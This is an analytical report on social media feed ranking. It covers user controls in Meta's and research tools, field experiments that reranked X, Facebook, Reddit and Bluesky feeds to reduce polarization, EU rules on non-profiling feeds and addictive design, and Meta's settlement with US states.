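Meta offers simpler controls. Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts in October 2022 and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The software has to infer why a user pressed one. Someone who presses "Not interested" on an angry post about a football transfer may want to see less football or fewer angry posts.

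Instagram's "Your Algorithm" tool lists the topics that the software predicts a person likes to see in Reels, Instagram's short videos. People can add or remove topics and tap on one to see sample videos, as Social Media Today reported when the tool reached all American users. They can also type in their own topics, and the recommendations change in real time, according to Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign*. Meta was then also developing a "Dear Algo" command for Threads, its network for short text posts. El Malki and colleagues describe the features announced for Instagram and Threads as control over topics.

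Facebook went further on 13 October 2026 by letting people edit their list of topics and tell a chatbot what they like, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. This affects both the main feed and Reels. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Meta's announcement invites people to explain "in your own words, what you want to see more or less of". The controls vary by region and device, according to Meta's *User Control*, a guide updated in March 2026.

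In Meta's Your Algorithm, new interests get extra weight for only a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). That suits someone planning a trip or following a tournament, but it works less well for a principle, because a person who wants respectful disagreement this week will probably want it next year too. In Bonsai, instructions stay in force until the user changes them, and the requests used to train CTRL-Rec include permanent rules.

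Nora can type her whole request into Facebook's box, but she can't be sure what Facebook will do with it. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for companies that post on Facebook, explains that language models interpret people's feedback alongside existing signals such as viewing behaviour, but that the October announcement gave no formula for how much the feedback counts. Facebook might look for respectful opponents of the charge, or it might add "traffic policy" to her interests and show her more people she agrees with. The follow-up questions look more promising for principles, because a complaint about a particular post can easily be about its tone.

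### Few people use controls, and many controls do little

Very few people use ranking controls, as Meta's experience with hidden like counts showed. The controls are also often ineffective, according to a 2023 Mozilla study cited by Carroll and colleagues.

Weak controls and low use probably make each other worse. Meta (2022) explained that when it built "Show more" and "Show less", it had far less data to train on than it had from likes, which supply billions of examples. The data was still valuable, because people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. But a model trained on so little data makes the controls weak, and people who see no effect stop using them.

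The Bonsai participants disagreed about whether existing controls work. One had repeatedly asked Twitter for less of something and kept getting it, and another had the same experience on Bluesky. But a third said that "Not interested" worked on Twitter and that careful clicking had produced a really good feed there. These are impressions, and a user can't easily tell whether a change in the feed came from the button.

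Plain language makes it easier to state a wish. A Bonsai participant who had built feeds with other tools said that five minutes with Bonsai achieved what would otherwise have taken hours. CTRL-Rec could also get around the shortage of data. Its training examples come from a language model's judgements, so a control could work properly before many people have used it.

There is less evidence that language reduces effort overall. CTRL-Rec's users found it much easier to express themselves, but they rated the total effort about the same as with filters. Some Bonsai participants found it tiring to work out what they wanted, and a better text box wouldn't help with that. One participant, who liked their Bonsai feed, wanted both "to be more in control" and "to continue to be lazy", and suggested a hybrid that would start from written wishes and then learn from behaviour. CTRL-Rec's formula does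 something close to this.

None of the three research teams measured how many people would use their controls without being asked. The teams paid their participants, who knew they were supposed to try the controls. Facebook's follow-up questions reduce users' work by reaching them while they are already reacting to a post. A Bonsai participant had wished for this kind of feedback. But the questions appear only after someone presses a button, which most people rarely do.

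El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while leaving its engagement ranking unchanged. It would help to measure what share of users make a request, and how much their feeds differ a month later from those of similar people who didn't.

### Who decides how much a request counts

Tools built outside a platform company could offer an alternative, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues needed a browser extension to collect posts from X. Bonsai works because Bluesky accepts feeds from anyone. CTRL-Rec would have to run inside a platform to affect retrieval.

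Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how Google restricted ad blockers. In 2019, Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system that limited the number and complexity of the rules ad blockers could apply, though it didn't ban any of them. Google gave security and performance as its reasons. Firefox kept the older system, so Chrome users who wanted the full versions of their ad blockers had to switch browsers. Extensions that reorder a feed could run into similar limits.

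Gamba and colleagues also argue that a service can get better for each user while users lose the means to challenge it. Their clearest example is spam filters, which improved inboxes while organised opposition to the filtering rules collapsed. Facebook's new controls could have the same effect. Nora may well get better posts by asking for them, but Meta still decides how much her request weighs against her clicks.

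## Field experiments that rank posts by social values

Researchers have ranked people's feeds by values the researchers chose, such as less hostility between political parties, to see whether readers' attitudes would change. Three large experiments did this around the 2024 US presidential election. Two slightly reduced affective polarization, and the third reduced the hostile political content in people's feeds without making the feeds less enjoyable.

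### From a definition to a score

Before software can rank posts by their effect on democracy, someone has to decide which features of a post matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, took their definition from an earlier social science experiment, which had listed eight threats to a healthy democracy:

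- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence by one's own side
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- a wish to keep away from the other side socially
- judging facts by which party they help

Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, explains the scoring. A language model picks out political posts, defined broadly to include news and social issues. It then counts how many of the eight attitudes each post expresses, and the software flags posts with at least four.

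The software would give a post a score of 4 and flag it if the post called the other party's voters traitors (hostility), demanded that their leaders be jailed without trial (support for an undemocratic practice), rejected any deal with them (opposition to cooperation) and urged readers to drop friends who support them (social distance). A post that only called those voters idiots would score 1 and keep its place, so a lot of ordinary rudeness falls below the threshold.

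In an earlier lab test, the model agreed with trained human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

### Moving posts on X

The researchers applied the score through a Chrome and Edge browser extension. When a participant opened the For You feed on X, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which scored them and returned them in a new order. This added about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed. The control groups had the same delay, so it couldn't explain any difference in the results.

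The team ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, 727 people either kept their usual feed or had the flagged posts moved far down. In the other, 529 people either kept their usual feed or had extra flagged posts inserted. The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three.

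Flagged posts had made up about 11% of what participants saw. Moving them down cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, and inserting more raised it by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American politics. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

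In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by almost 4 points). These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it isn't known whether the change in political feelings lasted longer.

About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This makes it less likely that people answered to please the researchers. But the study took place during an election campaign, and the participants all used X through a web browser, agreed to install the extension and already saw a fair amount of politics. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's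 (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, doubts that they represent the general population.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The preprint reports no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But people who saw fewer flagged posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.5%, compared with 0.7%. An experiment of this size can miss a loss that a company would care about. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that participants who saw fewer flagged posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

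### Five algorithms on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X and ran it from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit society, and a panel of academics judged the entries. They then tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. The control group was about twice the size of each of the other groups.

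The organisers' own algorithms use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also paid for part of that work. The classifiers are built on a language model trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. Uprank Bridging puts posts with the highest average scores for six qualities first: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team dropped a seventh quality, nuance, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise long comments.

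Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and "us against them" language. Toxicity covers insults, threats, attacks on identity and general rudeness.

Suppose a nurse posts an angry account of a hospital closure. It averages 0.45 on the six good qualities because it is personal, compassionate and well argued. It also scores 0.9 for moral outrage, 0.6 for insults and 0.6 for rudeness. Outrage is one of three parts of a combined measure that makes up a third of persuasion, so it lowers the post's score by 0.9/18 = 0.05. Insults and rudeness each lower it by 0.6/8 = 0.075, which leaves 0.25. A neighbour's polite question about the closure averages 0.30 and has no penalties, so it ranks below the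 nurse's post under Uprank Bridging but above it under the other version.

Both algorithms reordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. On average, they moved an item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The three competition entries changed which posts were in the feed:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a person's posts with ones that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans. GPT-4o looked for items such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration, or Texas producing more solar power than California. Some replacements came from sources the reader usually agreed with but took a position the reader didn't share. The inserted posts alternated between liberal- and conservative-leaning ones.
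- Diverse Approval replaced all posts about politics and social issues. GPT-4o-mini estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each possible replacement. A post needed at least 3 from both, and those with a higher "lower score" were more likely to be chosen. Community Notes also looks for approval from both sides, but it asks real people. The team did not systematically check the model's estimates.
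- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. The software matched posts to topics already in the person's feed, added no more than 15% to a day's posts and removed nothing.

### What changed and what didn't

The main measure of affective polarization combined the warm-to-cold ratings with how comfortable people felt having friends from each party. Across the five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. All five estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant on their own.

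| Algorithm | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
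| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Headline result | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only the version with penalties for toxic posts had a significant effect, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, and Add News did equally well without demoting anything. The results therefore don't show that demoting toxic posts matters more than promoting constructive ones.

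On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, from a typical 40. This change just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the combined measure passes it. Stray and colleagues consider it similar to the two-degree shift on X, but the earlier experiment measured only feelings towards the other party. In the Challenge, roughly half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

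People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but most other results were null. The researchers found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. They found no significant effect on knowledge of the news either, even for Add News, which they had designed to improve it. They also found no effect on anger, sadness or disgust in short surveys in the feed, possibly because few people answered them.

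Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The combined answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that news about the other side may be a "downer", and adds that the team did not test the algorithms on users and revise them before the experiment.

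### Was engagement sacrificed?

According to the headline figures of the paper, subtitled "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These changes are small because participants spent little time on the sites in their desktop browsers, about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X.

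Separate companies own the three platforms, so Meta would not benefit from extra time users spend on X. Four of the five algorithms caused a 7% loss, which is a sacrifice for a Facebook executive.

The subtitle has more support from total active time. The researchers preregistered a measure of active time "summed across all three treated platforms" (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03, so the experiment found no clear loss of total time but did not rule one out.

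The headline figures for time may also cover only two of the five algorithms. The paper presents them as averages across all five, but its supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms alone. A simple average of the five separate results is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. If the headline figures do cover only two algorithms, the average gain on X across all five is less than half the reported figure.

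Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic best supports the subtitle. It reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience, and total time fell by only 0.06 minutes a day, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarization and cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth.

In the announcement, Stray concludes more modestly that less polarization doesn't "necessarily" mean less engagement. A platform that had already found the best possible trade-off could not reduce polarization without losing engagement. X apparently hadn't found it, because some of the algorithms reduced polarization while people stayed longer. The team doesn't know why X differed from Facebook. The extra time also doesn't prove that users benefited, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues showed.

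### Dropout, desktops and an effect nobody would notice

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. About 17,100 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The final survey, in January 2025, had 3,739 respondents, although the plan had allowed for up to 12,000. Many people removed the extension almost immediately, perhaps because they were confused about when they would be paid.

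People with altered feeds were no more likely to skip the surveys than the control group, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result. But the result comes from people willing to keep a research extension installed for months, about 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

People had also been reading altered feeds for less than six months when they answered the last survey. The Jigsaw-based algorithms had been running for about four months. The other three algorithms had been running for just over three months on X and Reddit, and for less than three months on Facebook. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take around three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the experiment may have been only just long enough.

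The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw the platforms' usual feeds on their phones. To qualify, they had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some saw the altered ranking less than a third of the time. This limited exposure probably made the measured effects smaller.

Even so, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. A randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo two and a half years of growth. Other methods, such as a conversation or a quiz, shift the same scale by an average of 5.4 points, but their effect wears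 off and someone has to reach each person separately, whereas a ranking can run indefinitely for everyone.

### What a platform-wide change might add

A platform could apply an algorithm like these to its phone app, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues expect two further gains, which an experiment on a few thousand scattered people can't measure. People who are less polarized tend to share less polarizing posts, so their friends' feeds would improve too. Journalists, politicians and other frequent posters would also adapt to whatever the ranking rewarded.

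Adaptation could also do harm, because a ranking that rewards personal stories and compassion gives campaigners a reason to invent touching stories, and the classifiers score only how a post is written, not whether it is true. The drop in time spent on Facebook might also be larger if the ranking applied to phones. These effects could make the total benefit larger or smaller than the measured benefit, and only a platform could find out which.

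Several members of the team later built the recommender that became MySky, which offers a similar ranking on Bluesky. People choose to use it, so it can show whether such a feed attracts readers, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if everyone on a network had one.

### Mistaking loud users for typical ones

Brady, Finkel and colleagues (2026) studied a different harm in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. A feed full of hostile posts may mislead readers about how hostile other people are and what those people consider acceptable.

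Suppose a network has 100 users. Five of them each write ten hostile political posts a week, and the other 95 each write one calm post. Hostile posts make up 50 of the 145 posts, or 34%, although only 5% of users wrote them. If an engagement ranking shows each hostile post to three times as many people as each calm post, 61% of what readers see is hostile. A reader could reasonably conclude that most people on the network are angry and don't mind others being angry.

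The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to politically extreme users. The team built the feeds from about 20 million posts.

In weekly surveys, participants estimated what share of posts on Bluesky was toxic political content, how appropriate other users considered such posts, and how much each party disliked the other. These questions measured beliefs about other people, whereas the experiments on X and in the Challenge mainly measured participants' own feelings.

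*Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and toxic political posts, and that the redesigned feed reduced this amplification without hurting people's overall experience. Brady and colleagues argue that the amplified posts distort people's idea of what is normal in political discussion and make the parties seem to dislike each other more. *Nature* had reviewers assess the plan before the team collected data, which made it harder to change the hypotheses to fit the results.

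According to MediaCat's *Study*, Brady believes the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". The experiment gives only limited support for this. Participants had to keep their assigned feed as the default, log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so their continued use is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed by choice. Their survey answers are better evidence, because they cover how much participants enjoyed the feed and whether they intended to keep using Bluesky.

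Ranking by author may also give a calm and useful post fewer readers because the software classes its author as extreme, based on what they usually write. Ranking by post avoids this problem.

### Who may choose values for other people?

All three teams chose what counted as an improvement, and some of their choices are open to political dispute. Piccardi and colleagues used a list that counts opposition to cooperation between parties as a threat to democracy. But people sometimes refuse to compromise because they believe the other side's policy is gravely unjust. A post expressing only that attitude would keep its place, because the software moves a post only if it expresses at least four attitudes on the list. The Challenge's penalty for moral outrage has no such threshold, so even justified anger, like the nurse's, pushes a post down. Challenging Stereotypes would not insert strongly partisan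 or very pessimistic posts. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties, which puts a cause that one party rejects at a disadvantage.

Designers can answer that an engagement ranking isn't neutral either. This is a good reply to anyone who defends the existing ranking as neutral, but it doesn't show that researchers should be the ones to replace it.

Stray and colleagues also say that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. Their main measure fits this goal imperfectly because it counts any narrowing of the gap in warmth as progress, whether or not people have good reasons for their feelings. This includes narrowing that happens because people cool towards their own party, which few participants would have asked for.

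A fairer ranking should at least treat both parties alike. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference in how the reordering affected Democrats and Republicans. But they measured effects on readers, and a filter could affect both parties' readers equally while demoting far more posts by one party's supporters. In the Challenge, reported experience declined mainly among Democrats. News knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among everyone else, although there was no detectable effect overall. The researchers compared many subgroups, so these differences may be due to chance, but a platform would need to check for them.

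Consent partly answers the objection. Everyone in the experiment on X volunteered, received $20 and knew that the extension would alter their feed, though not whether they would see more or less hostility. The Challenge's recruitment text promised "small changes" to what people saw and described the researchers as "trying to make a better user experience", but did not mention feelings about the other party. Researchers have good reason to be vague, because people who know the purpose may change their answers, but this means participants agreed to have their feeds changed without agreeing to the particular value behind the change. Brady's team came closer to full consent by promising to explain the feed afterwards and let people keep it.

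Readers' consent also doesn't cover the people whose posts lose their audience. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". Readers could still find a demoted post if they scrolled far enough. This defence is weaker if a whole platform demotes the post, because hardly anyone might scroll that far. The defence doesn't apply to the two Challenge algorithms that removed posts.

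If a platform made such a ranking its default, it would apply to most users without their agreement, and the experiment on X suggests that most wouldn't notice. That makes the experiment cleaner, but people can't object to a change they don't know about. *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) points to growing interest in letting users decide which principles guide their feeds. This would settle the question of consent for readers but limit the effect, because few people use ranking controls, and those who enjoy attacking the other party are probably the least likely to switch on a feed that hides such attacks.

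A platform could instead publish its definitions, tell users that the ranking is on and let them switch it off in one step. It could also let a panel of users from both parties write the definitions, much as the Pittsburgh food charity's panel decided how to weigh poverty against distance. The academics who judged the Challenge entries were well placed to say which algorithms might reduce polarization, but expertise in polarization gives nobody a special right to decide whether people should see less moral outrage.

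## Legal duties to offer another feed: the European Union and the Meta settlement

Legislation can require a company to change what it offers all its users, whereas researchers can re-rank feeds only for people who install their software. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act doesn't specify what that feed should favour, and platforms have usually offered a chronological list, which also has drawbacks.

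### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 of the act covers online platforms that recommend content, apart from small companies. A platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language, naming the most important criteria and giving reasons for their relative importance. It must also list any options users have for changing the parameters, such as Meta's plain-language controls. If it offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly from the feed.

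A platform can explain its parameters without publishing a formula. The statement "We show you posts you are likely to interact with" gives a criterion, but readers couldn't tell from it how much more weight X gives a reply than a like.

Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. Bluesky has little more than 45 million users worldwide, so the duty doesn't apply to it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

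### A feed without profiling can favour almost anything

Article 38 restricts the data a ranking may use but lets the company decide what the ranking is for. When the duty took effect in August 2023, Meta gave Europeans the option to see Stories and Reels only from accounts they followed, newest first. TikTok's unpersonalised main feed showed videos popular locally and around the world.

Many other rankings would also qualify. Suppose a feed could show a tenant in Utrecht four posts: a cousin's new holiday photo, a widely shared joke about a minister, a broadcaster's report on rents, and an explanation of a new rent rule from a tenants' group.

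| Ranking rule | What the software needs to know | First post |
|---|---|---|
| Newest from followed accounts | time of posting, list of accounts followed | cousin's photo |
| Most liked in the country | total likes | joke about the minister |
| Reliable news outlets first | a list of outlets | report on rents |
| Approved by both landlords and tenants | ratings from each group | explanation of the rent rule |

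None of these rules predicts what this tenant will like. The second still ranks by engagement, but it uses everyone's reactions instead of the tenant's own, so a platform can offer it as the alternative to an engagement feed.

Conversely, some feeds built on principles would not qualify. CTRL-Rec uses a person's history to estimate how well an item fits their request, and MySky uses the reader's past likes to find some of its posts. A very large platform that offered either would still have to provide another feed without such predictions.

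Lawmakers have a good reason not to choose the principle themselves. If the act told platforms to favour constructive posts, officials would have to decide which posts across the EU were constructive, including posts that criticised those officials. A rule about data gives governments less influence over speech, but it leaves the company to choose the principle. More people could choose if the law required platforms to allow third-party feeds, as Bluesky does, but neither article requires this.

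### Bits of Freedom against Meta

An alternative feed is of little use if the app keeps switching back. Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands could choose a feed without profiling, but both apps switched them back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section, so they had to choose again each time.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this shortly before the national election of October 2025. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible and to keep a user's choice after they closed the app or moved around in it. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

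The court treated the constant switching back as a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from the choice they would otherwise make. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits such designs. The judge reasoned that a choice that doesn't last defeats the act's aim of giving people real control over how they see information.

The order was provisional because it came from fast-track proceedings, and it covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta announced an appeal and argued that the Commission and EU regulators should handle such questions, not national courts. The company has a point about consistency, because courts in the 27 member states could rule differently on the same button. But the Dutch court gave Bits of Freedom an order within weeks, in time for an election.

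The ruling concerned how people reach the other feed and keep it selected, so Meta could comply without changing the order of posts in either feed.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a wider consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing and several other practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this act and the KIDS Act, proposed the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

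The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed it the next day. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, so even if the two institutions agreed during 2027, companies would probably have until 2028 to comply.

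Article 17 covers addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. Services would have to let adults disable such features. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the test as whether a feature is "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use", so a company could not avoid the duty by saying it never meant to keep people scrolling.

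Two other provisions would make the off switch harder to evade. Consumer law mostly concerns decisions to buy, and scrolling through a free feed involves no purchase. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A design that distorts someone's decision to keep scrolling could therefore be unfair. Article 29 would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. An obvious target would be an off switch that resets itself whenever the user reopens the app, as Meta's feed choice did.

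### Would the act cover the ranking itself?

Most of the features listed under Article 17 affect how a service delivers content. Turning off autoplay stops the next video from starting by itself, but the platform can still choose that video by predicted engagement. The act's articles on personalisation deal with advertising and prices.

An engagement ranking could still come under the general test for addictive features. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design under the Digital Services Act. The features at issue included a "highly personalised" recommender, infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications (张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*).

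In early 2025, lawmakers were also considering more direct rules, including one that would let users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The European Parliament later asked for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

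Even if engagement ranking counted as an addictive feature, it would be unclear what switching it off meant. A video stays still when autoplay is off, but a feed has to show its posts in some order. The company could meet the request with a chronological list or with the most popular posts in the country. The Commission could make the rule more precise later, since Article 17 would let it update parts of the rules by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

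### An off switch or off by default

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the act leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made hard to get through. People blamed the law for the annoyance, and their frustration became an argument for weakening it. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for such features to be off by default.

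The Commission considered that option for all users but rejected it in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Disrupting business models would be a real cost to companies that sell advertising, but the prospect of that disruption is also a reason to expect the features to work as critics say. The concern about consumer experience depends on most people liking the features as they are.

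In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations on consumer law are unlikely to be typical TikTok users.

Meta's experience with hidden like counts is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Roughly fifty times as many people kept the counts hidden when that was the default as chose to hide them when it was not, so an off switch that people have to find may reach far fewer people than a changed default would. But many people did want to see like counts, since most of those given the new default switched them back on. Autoplay and endless scrolling may be harder to give up than like counts, or people may be happier to lose them. A trial of both designs could show which is true, and platforms already have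 the software to run one.

The impact assessment puts the benefits of the whole act at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time lost, and its recurring costs to business at €678 million, according to 张. That is about €20 of benefit for every euro of cost. But the benefits total also covers subscription traps, misleading prices and much else, and part of it depends on the value given to an hour of unwanted scrolling. It can't be used to judge whether the off switch alone would be worthwhile, or how much more a different default would achieve.

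Other consumer advocates are more positive. Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation called the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money online (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Companies may also build better switches than they did for cookies, because the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, the same limit as under the Digital Services Act.

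### Meta's settlement with American states

In the United States, state prosecutors have obtained changes by suing. On 26 August 2026, 51 attorneys general settled a lawsuit accusing Meta of designing addictive products for children. The settlement will change how young users interact with Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta also settled separately with Texas, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential payments under the two agreements at about $18 billion.

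A settlement can take effect without a new law, but it binds only the company that signs it, so a teenager who moves from Instagram to a competitor's app loses its protections. The Digital Services Act gives people of all ages the same right on every very large platform, though it requires less of the company than a detailed settlement can.

### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

Chronological feeds have become the usual legal alternative largely because they are simple to build and explain. They also look neutral because nobody at the company decides which posts deserve attention. Two large experiments have tested what happens when people use them.

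The first was the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram, from September to December, around the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Academic researchers and Meta randomly assigned 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to their usual feed or a chronological one for three months.

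The volunteers were heavy users. On Facebook, those who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%. An advertising company has little reason to promote a feed that reduces time on its platform by that much.

The chronological feeds also had different content:

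| Share of content seen | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | up about 15% | up about 5% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | up about 70% | up about 20% |

These changes are relative to the usual feed, where untrustworthy sources made up only a small part of the content. On Facebook, posts that were uncivil or contained slurs fell by nearly half, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The feed thus became more polite but less reliable. Engagement ranking had probably promoted insults because they draw comments, and a chronological feed removes that boost along with the quality signals.

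The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform, enough to detect fairly small effects. Like the later field experiments, however, it could not measure what would happen if everyone switched.

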